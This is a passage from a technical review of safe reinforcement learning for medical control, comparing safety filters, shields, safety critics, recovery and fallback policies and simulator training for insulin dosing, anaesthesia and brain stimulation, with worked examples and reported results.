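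Repeated runs differ mostly in their random numbers. The 10,000 SafeOpt runs all used one score function, and the three race car runs all used the same type of car on the same task. This is like treating one patient many times, which shows how much chance affects that patient's outcome but shows little about outcomes in other patients.

Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions, took 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and checked how often the true function left the confidence bounds with β = 2. On average this happened in 27% of the data sets, but the standard deviation between functions was 39 percentage points. Such a large spread means the bounds nearly always held for many functions and nearly always failed for some others. If patients vary in a similar way, a controller that performs well on average could be dangerous for a minority of them every day, and a test on one simulated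 body would probably miss that minority.

Robots also fail quickly and visibly. The drone's manoeuvre took five seconds and overhead cameras recorded its position, so the researchers had the full result of each trial before they started the next. In diabetes, the effects of insulin doses overlap for hours, and damage from high glucose takes years to develop. Repeated mild lows can also weaken the symptoms that warn a person of the next one, which can make the same glucose reading more dangerous over time. A safety score calculated separately for each day would miss this added danger.

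## Benchmark and robot tests of safety filters, fallback policies and prior data

SafeOpt and SBSRL account for safety when choosing each trial. Another approach lets the learning algorithm propose any action but places an already trusted component, such as a dose limit, a conventional controller or a policy trained on old data, between the algorithm and the patient. Designers can then use an ordinary learning algorithm and check the trusted component separately. In the tests below, the number of failures during training ranged from none, where that component contained a good enough model of the system, to thousands, where it had to learn what leads to failure.

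### The nearest allowed dose

A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks unsafe. The usual replacement is the allowed action closest to the proposal, so that the filter changes the learner's choice as little as possible. If the learner proposes an insulin dose p, the filter gives the dose u that solves

minimise (u − p)²  subject to  0 ≤ u ≤ M − insulin on board

where M is the most insulin that may be active at one time. One simple way to set M is

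M = (glucose − lowest acceptable glucose) ÷ sensitivity

If glucose is 180 mg/dL, must not go below 80, and falls by 40 per unit of insulin, M is (180 − 80) ÷ 40 = 2.5 units. If 1.25 units from earlier doses are still active, the patient may receive at most 1.25 more. The filter therefore cuts a proposed dose of 3 units to 1.25 and leaves a dose of 0.8 unchanged. Before a meal, M rises by the insulin needed to cover the carbohydrate. If the device also gives glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, the designer has to decide how large a change in one drug is equivalent to a one-unit change in the other.

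This filter depends on its estimate of the patient's insulin sensitivity. If one unit actually lowers this patient's glucose by 60, the filter still allows 2.5 active units, which would lower glucose to 180 − 150 = 30. A designer could guard against this by assuming a drop of 100 per unit for everyone. M would then be 1 unit, which is less than the amount already active, so the patient would get no more insulin. A learner using that filter would rarely observe the effect of a normal correction dose.

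A filter also cannot remove insulin that has already been given. If an unplanned run brings glucose down to 100 while 1.25 units are active, M falls to 0.5 and the filter cuts the next dose to zero, but glucose still falls toward 50. A good filter therefore has to reject any dose that could lead to a situation where no later action is safe.

Designers also have to decide whether the learner records the dose it proposed or the dose the patient received when the filter changes it. If the learner proposes 3 units, the patient gets 1.25, and the learner records the result as the effect of 3, large doses will look harmless. The resulting policy may work well with the filter but be dangerous if the filter is removed.

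### Shields that loosen as data arrive

Computer scientists call a filter a *shield* if it overrides any action that cannot be proved safe under a model of the system. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, built shields that start with cautious assumptions and relax them as measurements come in. Their main example is a train that must stop before a point on the track.

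Suppose the train is moving at 20 metres per second, makes one decision per second, and can speed up or brake at 1 metre per second squared. If it speeds up for another second, it covers 20.5 metres and reaches 21 metres per second, and it then needs 21² ÷ 2 = 220.5 metres to stop. The shield therefore allows it to speed up only if at least 241 metres remain, and otherwise applies the brakes. This rule prevents the train from reaching a state in which braking is too late, and an insulin filter should look ahead in the same way.

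Suppose the track has an unknown slope that could increase acceleration and reduce braking by up to 0.5 each. In the worst case, speeding up for a second takes the train to 21.5 metres per second, and it then needs 462 metres to stop, so the shield requires 483 metres in all. Measurements showing that the track is nearly level bring the requirement back toward 241 metres. An insulin shield could similarly start by assuming that one unit may lower glucose by 100, which allows 1 active unit at a glucose of 180, and allow 2 units once the data show that the drop is at most 50 per unit.

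Noisy measurements can mislead the shield, so the designer sets a *safety budget*, the total probability that any of its estimated limits is wrong. Each update uses part of the budget, and when none is left the limits stop changing. Averaging measurements allows a smaller margin for the same share of the budget. If an update may be wrong with a probability of 0.1%, a limit based on one reading needs a margin of about 3.1 standard deviations of the noise, but a limit based on the average of nine readings needs only 1.0. Waiting for nine readings takes time, and the slope may have changed by then. Feng and colleagues let the program learn when to use the budget. The program has to decide which readings to use before it sees their values, since it could otherwise choose the ones whose noise happened to be favorable.

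The experiments compared learners with no shield, an adaptive shield, and a shield that kept its initial assumptions. Each task had a budget of either 0.1% for all of training or one in 10 million per episode.

| Simulated task | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in training, either shield | Final score, no shield | Final score, adaptive shield | Final score, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
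| Train on one hilly track | 110.7 | 0 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensors | 102.7 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensors | 94.3 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 325.7 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987.0 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The adaptive shield prevented every crash and lost little performance in most tasks. With the fixed shield, the robot at the river learned nothing useful. It had a lamp and could see the bridge only from nearby, but the fixed shield ignored what the lamp revealed and so could never allow a crossing. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to walk to the bank, switch on the lamp and follow the river until it found the bridge. A cautious insulin filter needs a similar way to gather information safely, such as small changes in dose whose effects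 show up in the sensor readings.

The zeros in the table depend on the shield's equations, because the proof holds only if the real system behaves as the shield's model permits. The simulated trains and aircraft did so by design. Experts can write down the physics of a braking train with some confidence, but equations for a person's glucose leave out much more, including stress, illness and unannounced snacks. Checking the mathematics is easier than writing an accurate model. Of the 32 statements the shields needed, 27 took little or no human effort to prove, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

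### Critics that learn from failures

If there is no model for building a shield, a program can learn from experience which actions are dangerous. A *safety critic* is a neural network that estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure and blocks actions whose estimate is too high.

An early and influential version comes from Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. Their critic overestimates danger on purpose. During training, it raises its risk estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data, so untried actions look riskier than they probably are. Before each step, the program draws an action from its policy and accepts it only if the estimate is at most

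(1 − γ) × (allowed failure rate − failure rate in the last batch of episodes)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an allowed rate of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate was 5%, the threshold is negative, and no probability can pass. The program draws up to 100 actions, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. It also limits how much the policy can change in one update, so that the new policy's failure rate stays close to the old one's.

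In five simulated robot tasks, such as pushing a block without toppling it, the method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. It still failed during training, because the critic could learn what failure is only from examples. Even with the allowed rate set to zero, Bharadhwaj and colleagues saw quite a few failures, which they attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. At one episode per day, that would be about 16 months of insulin treatment, and most of the failures would occur near the beginning.

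In diabetes, a critic could learn about mild failures without causing new ones, because stored sensor data already contain many readings below 54 mg/dL. Sensors cannot detect severe events, so the critic could not learn about those from the same data.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that if the critic greatly overestimates the risk, no action passes and the program stops. The limit of 100 draws prevents this, but it sometimes lets the program take actions above the threshold, so the safety guarantee does not hold early in training. Stricter safety limits also slowed learning in their tests.

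In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) start training with a very low limit on safety cost and raise it step by step to the real limit. The program raises the current limit when the cost in the latest round is well below it and lowers the limit when the cost is well above it. They had noticed that stricter limits led to smaller bursts of cost, perhaps because a policy quickly learns to avoid the most dangerous actions.

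Sootla and colleagues also add the remaining allowance to the state. Suppose a patient is allowed 12 low glucose readings a day. At noon, with glucose at 110, a sensible dose depends on whether 2 or 10 of the 12 have already occurred, and a policy based only on the glucose level doesn't have that information. In their simulations, these changes could make training safer, but they consider it nearly impossible to avoid every violation without a model or a safe starting policy.

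### Switching to a recovery policy

A veto is useful only if the learner can come up with a safe action. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, train a separate *recovery policy* to provide one. Before online learning begins, their method, FARL, uses recorded data to train the task policy, the recovery policy and a model that predicts the risk of failure over the next few steps. If the predicted risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts in place of the task policy. Only the task policy changes during online learning. It learns from the action that the robot actually took, which avoids the recording error described above.

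Li and colleagues tested FARL on four simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushes or kicks an object, and counted the episodes with a failure that would need human help. Over a million steps of learning, FARL had on average 43.6% fewer of these episodes than the same learning method without the safety components. They also replaced each safety component in turn with a simpler one.

| Simulated task | FARL | Simpler critic that does not simulate future steps | Planning in place of the recovery policy |
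|---|---|---|---|
| Push within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push around a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both components helped, especially with the rolling ball, but the best version still failed hundreds or thousands of times.

FARL trained a real robot arm for 50 episodes on each of three tasks. The number of steps in a failed state fell by 73.1% on average, and average performance was 11.3% higher than without the protection. Part of the performance gain may not come from learning, since FARL already scored higher than the comparison method before online training began. The comparison method finished slightly ahead on the task with the fragile object.

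FARL needs examples of failure in advance. In simulation, the team collected 20,000 to 200,000 steps of data containing failures by adding random noise to the starting policy. For the real robot, a person steered the arm into failures by remote control, and recording all the examples took 30 to 60 minutes per task. Nobody could deliberately cause failures in patients, so the examples for a medical version would have to come from old records or a simulator.

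Predicting a few steps ahead was enough for a robot pushing an object, but insulin acts so slowly that such short predictions would show the danger only after the dangerous dose had been given.

The proof that FARL improves both safety and performance assumes that safe actions also earn more reward on average than risky ones. That is plausible when a failure ruins the task. In insulin dosing, though, a large dose may produce better glucose on most days and a dangerous low on a few. A reward that gives little weight to rare lows could then favour the risky dose.

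### Mixing with a trusted controller

A learner can also share control with a trusted controller from the start. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, average the two proposed actions:

action = β × trusted action + (1 − β) × learned action

The trusted action comes from model predictive control, which here uses an estimated model of the patient and fixed safety limits. The weight β on this action depends on the state and starts close to 1. If the controller proposes 2 units and the learner proposes 6, the patient gets 2.2 units when β is 0.95 and 4 units when β is 0.5. As the learner gathers data on a common situation, such as the hour after breakfast, β falls in that situation if the learner's doses appear to give better results. In a rare situation, such as a fever, β stays high.

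Two of their four simulated tests involve glucose control after a meal, one with insulin alone and the other with both insulin and glucagon. The second test has 12 internal variables, 11 of them hidden from the controller. An episode ended in failure when glucose crossed a safety boundary. The table gives the average number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, over five runs.

| Method | Insulin only | Insulin and glucagon |
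|---|---|---|
| Mixing with a changing weight | 0 | 0 |
| Trusted controller alone, no learning | 0 | 0 |
| Learned correction added to the controller's dose | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| Learner with a learned "editor" that changes unsafe doses | 6.8 | 74.6 |
| CPO, a learner with a safety limit | 8.0 | 72.4 |
| SAC, a learner with no safety limit | 19.0 | 59.4 |

The safety limit in CPO did little to protect the patient during training, because CPO needed data from failures before it could estimate how unsafe its actions were. Tian and colleagues also trained the last three methods in the table on the estimated patient model first. This reduced their failures on the actual simulated patient, but only the editor method avoided them completely, and only in the insulin-only test. After training, the mixed policy controlled glucose better than the trusted controller alone.

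Five runs of 100 episodes without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.6% on the failure rate per episode, by the rule of three, but only for one simulated patient. To imitate other patients, the team varied two properties of the simulated body. In models of this kind, these set how quickly insulin leaves the blood and how quickly its effect fades. Failures occurred only when both were at most three-eighths of the values in the controller's model, so that insulin acted for much longer than the controller predicted. The trusted controller caused all of these failures. In some cases the learner eventually corrected the controller's errors, but only after failures had occurred.

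The controller therefore tolerated an error of up to a factor of about 2.7. That is a wide margin, but insulin needs varied even more among the adults Castagna and colleagues studied. The two measures are not directly comparable, but a single model of an average patient would probably be too inaccurate for some people.

Averaging two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. The average of two safe insulin doses is normally safe, but a car that averages "pass the tree on the left" with "pass it on the right" will hit the tree. The weight β also has no fixed lower limit. The proof of convergence relies on β falling to zero once the learner has found the best policy, and averaging then no longer restrains the learner. Because β depends on the learner's own estimates of reward, it can fall too early if those are wrong. A filter on the final dose would still apply in that case, and a device could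 use both methods.

### Falling back on a policy known to be safe

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a cautious policy as a fallback and also as a guide to what the learner should improve. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a *policy prior*, a safe but mediocre policy from a simulator or old records. At each step it checks whether

cost so far today + worst plausible cost of taking this action and then following the prior < limit

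The learner acts if the failures so far plus a pessimistic estimate of those still to come are within the limit, and otherwise the prior policy acts. Suppose a patient may have an average of 3 low readings a day and has had 1 by noon. The learner proposes a large lunch dose. The pessimistic estimate is that this dose, followed by the usual settings for the rest of the day, would lead to 1.5 more low readings. The total of 2.5 is below 3, so the patient gets the large dose. If the estimate were 2.2, the total would be 3.2, and the patient would get the usual dose.

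As in the algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, the pessimistic estimates fall as data accumulate, so the learner acts more often. Between episodes, the learner trains in the learned model. Each simulated episode ends when the prior would take over, and the final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would earn from that point. The learner gains by avoiding the takeover only if it can do better than the prior. In some earlier methods, designers had to choose this final reward by hand.

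Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. One condition is that, from every state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best allowed policy. Ordinary pump settings may meet the daily limit on average but fail this condition after heavy exercise or during an illness.

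In five simulated tasks, the team trained the prior on altered physics and then let SOOPER learn on the correct physics. SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout training in all five. The team also tested it on a real race car, in much the same task as the SBSRL test, starting from a prior trained in a simulator. By the end, the car earned about twice as much reward as the prior, and the measured cost stayed within the limit in all five runs. Five successful runs cannot rule out a 45% chance that a run breaks the limit. As with SBSRL, the results report costs relative to a limit, not the number of failures.

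### Updating a policy trained on old data

*Offline-to-online* learning starts with a policy trained on records and continues training it on the real system. This can considerably reduce the number of trials, but the first updates can make the policy worse.

Suppose the records for a meal contain only doses between 3 and 6 units. The program's estimates of how well those doses work are reasonably good, but its estimate for 9 units is a guess. If that estimate is too high, the first online updates move the policy toward 9 units, and the error shows up when the patient's glucose drops. Correcting it can then disturb the estimates for other doses, since a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Li and colleagues note that standard online algorithms often severely degrade a policy trained offline when applied to it directly. Fox and colleagues saw a similar loss of safety when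 they adjusted a policy from one virtual patient to another.

One remedy is to limit how much each update changes the policy. The method underlying FARL removes the incentive to raise or lower any action's probability by more than a set fraction per update. If the fraction is 20%, there is no incentive to raise a probability of 10% above 12% in one update. After ten such updates, however, the probability could reach 62%. The limit does not prevent a policy from getting worse, but it gives staff time to notice.

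Adding a standard safety algorithm at this stage may not help. Li and colleagues continued training the same starting policy with FARL and with three algorithms that enforce a cost limit. On the task of pushing an object within a boundary, FARL reached an average return of 4,594, while the best of the three reached 421. On the fragile-object task, one of the three ended with a return of −995. The team suggests that these algorithms pulled the policy away from situations covered in its earlier training.

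SOOPER avoids much of this problem by keeping the old policy available as a fallback while the new one learns. Wendl and colleagues tested it with a prior trained only on 2 million recorded steps from a simulated robot, and it stayed within the cost limit and ended with a higher reward than the comparison methods. At one glucose reading every five minutes, one person would take 19 years to produce 2 million readings, but an insulin pump maker could collect that many from 1,000 users in a week. Those records would come from other people, so the prior would still need to be cautious enough to be safe for a new patient.

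### From many simulated patients to a new one

*Meta-learning* prepares a program to adapt quickly by training it on many related tasks. In medicine, the tasks could be simulated patients with different bodies. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, add a safety limit that applies while the program adapts to a new case. Their algorithm first does the following in simulation:

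1. It draws many patients at random and keeps a smaller set of representative ones, so that nearly every possible patient is similar to at least one of them.
2. It finds a nearly optimal policy for each representative patient and records the reward and safety cost that the policy should produce.
3. It finds one policy that is safe for all of them, with some room to spare.

A new patient starts on the policy that is safe for everyone. The algorithm then picks the candidate policy with the highest predicted reward and uses it for a small share of episodes. If the average results differ too much from the prediction, the new patient is not like the candidate's representative patient, so the algorithm drops the candidate and tries the next. If the results match the prediction, it raises the share.

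The safety margin of the starting policy determines how fast the share can grow. In the paper's formulas, the first share is

margin ÷ (margin + 2 ÷ (1 − γ))

leaving out a small allowance for errors made in training. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 2, out of a possible 10, the first share is 2 ÷ 22, or 9%. It then rises to 13%, 18%, 25% and 34%, and reaches 85% at the eleventh step. The formula for how long each step must last is much less encouraging. With 100,000 planned episodes and a 5% chance of error, it requires about 13,000 episodes on the starting policy before the first increase. As with the earlier theorems, the formula covers the worst case, and a practical version would have to move much faster.

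As in Zuo and Stradi's method, the safety limit applies to the average over a random choice between policies. During the 9% stage, a patient could therefore spend about one day in eleven on a policy that is unsafe for them.

Learning could take far fewer episodes if patients vary in only a few ways, because the number of episodes in the proof grows with the number of representative patients and does not depend on the number of states. Ten representative patients might cover the range if patients differ in one property, but 100,000 are needed if they differ in five independent properties with ten levels each. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

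The test used a grid of 49 squares, not simulated patients. A robot had to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe squares, and the amount of random error in its movements differed in each new task. With little error, the best route was a short path between the unsafe squares, and with more error it was a long detour. Over ten new tasks, the method stayed within the safety limit and lost about half as much reward during learning as the best comparison method, which was also safe. The starting policy was easy to find because a route that is safe with the most error is also safe with less.

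Patients do not always line up from easy to hard in this way. In the earlier example of two people whose safe insulin doses do not overlap, no single starting policy is safe for both, so the method's central assumption fails. A doctor would sort patients into groups before treatment, for example by current daily insulin dose, and find a safe starting policy for each group. The guarantee also covers only new patients from the same population as the simulated ones, so someone with a condition that the simulator leaves out could be at risk from the first day.

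## Training on simulated patients and testing the result on people

The methods described so far try to protect the robot or patient that the algorithm is learning on. Most medical researchers instead do all the learning on simulated patients. They write equations that imitate a patient, train a policy on them for as long as it takes, and then test the fixed policy on people under supervision. These people are exposed only to the mistakes that the finished policy still makes.

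A fixed policy is also easier to get approved. Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, considered a controller that would keep learning on the patient, but chose a fixed one because they wanted approval for a human study and it is easier to argue that an unchanging policy is safe. A few systems, such as the insulin advisor ABBA, do keep adjusting to their user.

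### How a virtual diabetes patient works

The best-known medical simulator is the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, built by researchers at the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padua. It follows glucose and insulin through the body with about a dozen linked equations. The equation for glucose in the blood adds what flows in and subtracts what flows out:

change in glucose = liver output + absorption from the gut − use by the brain − use by muscle and fat − loss in urine

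Suppose that, half an hour after lunch, the liver releases 1 mg of glucose per kilogram of body weight each minute and the gut absorbs 6. The brain uses 1, muscle and fat use 3, and none leaves in urine. The net gain is 3 mg per kilogram per minute. This glucose spreads through about 1.9 decilitres of fluid per kilogram, so its concentration rises by about 1.6 mg/dL a minute, or 8 mg/dL in the five minutes between sensor readings.

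Other equations supply these terms. Insulin passes through two stages under the skin before it reaches the blood, then takes more time to act on the muscles and liver. The virtual patient therefore responds slowly to a dose, as a real one does. A virtual patient is a list of values for the constants in the equations, such as how fast the stomach empties and how strongly insulin acts.

Many researchers use Simglucose, a free version with 30 virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. Its built-in models of commercial pumps and sensors include errors such as sensor drift and delayed insulin delivery (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*). The researcher sets the times and sizes of the meals.

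According to Huang and colleagues, the FDA accepts the UVA/Padova simulator in place of animal tests for new type 1 diabetes treatments. A developer can therefore go straight from the simulator to a small human study, but the human study is still necessary. Few other treatments have a simulator that is accepted in place of animal tests.

### How much practice a policy needs

Fox and colleagues needed 16.5 years of simulated data per virtual patient, or about 6,000 days each and 180,000 patient-days for 30 virtual patients. In test runs from the first 1,000 days of training, more than 17% of ten-day runs failed catastrophically. If training itself went about as badly, each virtual patient had at least 17 catastrophic failures in those 1,000 days, and the 30 together had more than 500.

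The finished policies did well on the same simulator. Huang and colleagues report that, over 2.1 million simulated hours, Fox and colleagues' method cut total time in hypoglycaemia by 99.8% compared with methods that did not use reinforcement learning. It also did not require patients to estimate their carbohydrate intake.

Moore and colleagues gave their propofol controller far more practice. The program read a brain-activity index every five seconds and chose one of 15 infusion rates, from zero to 6 millilitres a minute. The index runs from 0 (no electrical activity) to 100 (awake), and the reward was the negative of the index's distance from its target. Training took 50 million episodes of 83 minutes each, or about 7,900 years of continuous anaesthesia, which a desktop computer simulated in about a week.

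The program needed so much practice partly because it stored what it learned in a table. Six numbers with ten levels each described the patient's state, so the table had a million entries for each infusion rate and 15 million in all. Updating one entry did not directly change its neighbours. The worst-case theorems also assume that learning about one entry gives no information about the others, which is why their episode counts are so high.

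### A limiter that starts partway through training

Huang and colleagues tried to make training shorter and safer for insulin. Their program learns a dosing policy for each virtual patient and uses the same data to train a second network that predicts the next glucose reading. When the typical prediction error falls below 15 mg/dL, the program starts to check the policy's doses:

1. It simulates 30 possible courses for the next 30 minutes. The policy proposes the doses and the second network predicts the glucose.
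2. It discards every course in which glucose goes outside set limits.
3. It picks the remaining course with the highest total reward, gives the first dose of that course, and trains the policy to choose it.
4. If no course remains, it multiplies the policy's dose by a correction factor.

The correction factor is

c × (glucose now ÷ 112.5) × (glucose now ÷ previous glucose)²

where c is 0.8 in the late evening and 0.6 in the first hours after midnight. Taking c as 1 during the day, a glucose of 90 that was 100 five minutes earlier gives 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65, so the patient gets 65% of the proposed dose. At 1 a.m. the patient would get 39%. Below 54 mg/dL the factor is zero.

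The factor can also raise a dose. If glucose is 225 and was 205 five minutes earlier, the factor is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, so the patient would get 2.4 times the dose the policy proposed. The formula has no term for insulin that is still active, although too much active insulin is the usual reason a correction goes wrong.

The 30-minute prediction is also too short to cover the full effect of a dose, so a dose can pass the check and still cause low glucose an hour later. The check can still stop the program from giving more insulin when glucose is already falling from earlier doses.

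Each policy trained for 400,000 decisions, or about 3.8 years of simulated treatment, less than a quarter of what Fox and colleagues used. Policies trained with the limiter reached good rewards sooner than those trained without it. But the limiter cannot work until the prediction network is accurate, so it gives no protection at the start of training, when the policy is at its worst. Huang and colleagues report training mostly as reward curves, and their glucose results come from 100 one-day tests of each finished policy.

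In the ten virtual adults, the new method kept glucose in range 72.5% of the time, about 38 minutes a day more than the 69.9% achieved by standard insulin doses calculated from meals announced 20 minutes ahead. With the new method, the adults also spent about 10 more minutes a day below 70 mg/dL (1.5% of the time against 0.9%), though time below 54 was about the same. The new method had no information about meals, so matching the standard doses is a good result.

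In the ten virtual children, the method did worse than the standard doses on every measure. Huang and colleagues suggest that children's glucose is harder to predict because children are more sensitive to insulin and their needs fluctuate more. The simulator uses the same equations for children as for adults, with different constants. Simulation let the researchers find that the method failed for a whole age group before trying it on a real child, and inexpensive tests like this are one of the best uses of a simulator.

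### Learning to stimulate the brain in seconds

In Parkinson's disease, groups of neurons deep in the brain fire too strongly in step, at 13 to 35 cycles a second. Doctors call this beta activity. Deep brain stimulation reduces it with electrical pulses from an implanted electrode. Most devices send the same pulses all day, which drains the battery and can cause side effects such as slurred speech. A controller that adjusts the pulses to the patient's beta activity could reduce both the battery drain and the side effects.

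Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, trained a controller, SEA-DBS, on a computer model of the affected brain regions with ten neurons in each group. Every two milliseconds the controller decides whether to send a pulse. It earns a positive reward when average beta activity is below a threshold and a negative one when it is above.

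Two changes to a standard learning algorithm are meant to reduce the data it needs. The first is a network that learns to predict the reward of each choice and adds its prediction to the signal that trains the policy. The second controls exploration by adding random noise to the program's score for each choice and gradually reducing the noise's effect, so the choices vary a lot at first and become more consistent later.

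SEA-DBS trained for 150 episodes of 60 milliseconds each, or nine seconds of brain activity. In one comparison it reduced average beta activity to 302 units, against 328 for the standard algorithm, a difference of 8%. The standard algorithm was not a strong baseline because it was designed for continuous actions, and this task has only two possible actions.

The same nine seconds of data could not be collected from a patient in the same way, because each of the 150 episodes began with the model reset to its starting state, which nobody can do with a brain. The episodes are also very short. At 13 cycles a second, one cycle takes 77 milliseconds, longer than a whole episode. Using a similar brain model, Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026) found in *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation* that recordings under 500 milliseconds were too unreliable to tell better settings from worse ones.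 A controller for patients would probably need much longer episodes.

Gupta and colleagues use a *bandit* algorithm, a simple form of reinforcement learning that chooses from a fixed list of actions and estimates the average reward of each. It does not try to predict how an action changes what happens later. Their list has 31 settings: six pulse frequencies combined with five strengths, plus no stimulation. The algorithm does the following:

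1. It tries every setting once, for one second each.
2. It ranks them by a reward that mostly reflects low beta activity, with smaller terms for using less energy and leaving longer gaps between pulses.
3. It drops the six worst settings.
4. It then usually picks the best remaining setting, but chooses at random 20% of the time at first, and less often in each later round.

The method settled on one setting in under two minutes, with no training beforehand. That setting reduced beta activity to about half the level in the model of a healthy brain, and used less stimulation than either typical fixed settings or a neural-network controller. These comparisons leave out the exploration stage. The reward also keeps rising as beta activity falls below the healthy level, and the model cannot show whether that would be good for a patient.

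On a patient, the 31-second first stage would be real exploration, including stimulation at twice the typical strength and five times the strength the algorithm eventually chose. Gupta and colleagues took the range from earlier work that found it safe in living subjects. A patient can still find some settings in a safe range unpleasant, and the algorithm lets the patient reject them. In one simulated test, a patient rejected the best setting at round 75, and the algorithm had settled on the second best by round 111.

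The algorithm restarts when a timer runs out or when beta activity changes, so it would keep exploring throughout the device's life. If it restarted once an hour and tried all 31 settings for one second each, the patient would spend more than 12 minutes a day on trials. One second may also be too short to judge a setting, because some symptoms of Parkinson's disease take minutes or hours to respond.

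The table compares the simulated experience behind each controller, converted to time.

| Study | Treatment | Experience to learn one policy | What it reports about failures during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Insulin | 16.5 years | Over 17% of test runs failed for the first 1,000 days |
| Huang and colleagues | Insulin | 3.8 years | Rewards, and how often the limiter acted |
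| Moore and colleagues | Propofol | About 7,900 years | No count |
| Ravivarapu and colleagues | Brain stimulation | 9 seconds | No count |
| Gupta and colleagues | Brain stimulation | Under 2 minutes | No count |

The brain responds to a pulse within milliseconds, while blood glucose responds to insulin over hours, so the times can't be used to rank the methods. Both brain-stimulation studies showed their savings only in simulation, using models that don't represent speech, mood or movement, so they could not have measured the side effects that matter to patients.

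### One policy for many simulated patients

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) builds simulators from the records of individual hospital patients, whereas the simulators above start from equations that experts wrote. Each *MedGym* simulator combines simple equations for the body with a neural network that learns to correct the equations' errors for that patient. It can predict the patient's state after any length of time, so a policy can choose when to act as well as what to do. The policy trains in the simulator instead of learning directly from records of past treatment.

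For sepsis, they built 770 such simulators from a public database of intensive care records and set 70 aside for testing. They trained policies on one patient's own simulator, a model of ten similar patients, or a model of 100 patients, then tested all the policies on the 70 test simulators. They did the same for patients with dangerously low blood pressure, using ten test patients. The table shows the results for policies that act at regular intervals.

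| Policy trained on | Sepsis: final organ failure score (lower is better) | Sepsis: time with lactate below 4 mmol/L | Low blood pressure: time at or above 65 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own simulator | 5.6 | 97.5% | 77.8% |
| A group of similar patients | 6.6 | 91.5% | 76.6% |
| All training patients | 7.3 | 89.2% | 52.7% |

The policies trained on each patient's own simulator did best, but doctors could not use them for a new patient because such a simulator needs the record of the patient's stay, which does not exist on the day of admission. The results show how much a perfect match between simulator and patient would help. A policy for a group of similar patients achieves part of that gain for sepsis and, in this test, most of it for low blood pressure.

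Results varied widely around the averages. For the sepsis policy trained on all patients, the percentage of time with safe lactate had a standard deviation of 29 points. If one patient in nine were above the lactate limit all the time and the others never were, the mean would be 89% and the standard deviation 31 points, close to the reported figures. The policy therefore probably kept lactate safe nearly all the time in most patients but left it unsafe most of the time in a minority.

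Letting policies with a safety limit choose the time of each decision made them much safer in the earlier test on a single simulated patient with sepsis, but the results were mixed across the benchmark's 70 patients. Flexible timing slightly reduced the time with safe lactate at two of the three levels. For low blood pressure, it raised the share of safe time from 77.8% to 96.3% for the individual policies but lowered it from 76.6% to 61.8% for the group policies. Wang and colleagues trained each policy only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

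### Fifteen volunteers under propofol

Moore and colleagues trained a propofol controller in simulation and then tested it on people. The training used a single virtual patient, a 21-year-old man weighing 75 kilograms, and varied only the speed at which the drug reached his brain, by up to 25% either way between episodes. Before the human study, they tested the fixed policy on 1,000 virtual patients who differed in age, size and sensitivity to the drug, with random surgical disturbances and measurement noise. The goal was to keep the index within 5 points of the target at least 80% of the time, and the median was 82.4%.

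The team then tested the policy on 15 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 26 in an operating room at Stanford, with an anaesthetist present. Each volunteer spent about half an hour at a target of 40 and another half hour at 60, which is lighter anaesthesia. At each level the team applied an electrical stimulus to the thigh to imitate the pain of surgery. The controller brought the index back to the target after each stimulus.

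The paper's summary reports that the median volunteer spent 85.5% of the time within 5 points of the target, above the goal, but in its table of individual volunteers the median is 76%, and only four of the 15 reached 80%. Both the summary and the table show that control was worse at the deeper level. Moore and colleagues suggest that a heavily dosed patient responds less to each extra amount of the drug and clears it more slowly.

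The volunteers could also fall asleep naturally, which the virtual patients could not. When the target rose from 40 to 60, the controller stopped the drug and waited for the index to rise. In five of eight volunteers it stayed low, even when the estimated drug level had fallen nearly to that of a waking person. The anaesthetist suspected that they had fallen asleep naturally, and roused them by speaking to them and shaking a shoulder. In the simulator, a low index always meant that the drug or some disturbance was acting on the patient.

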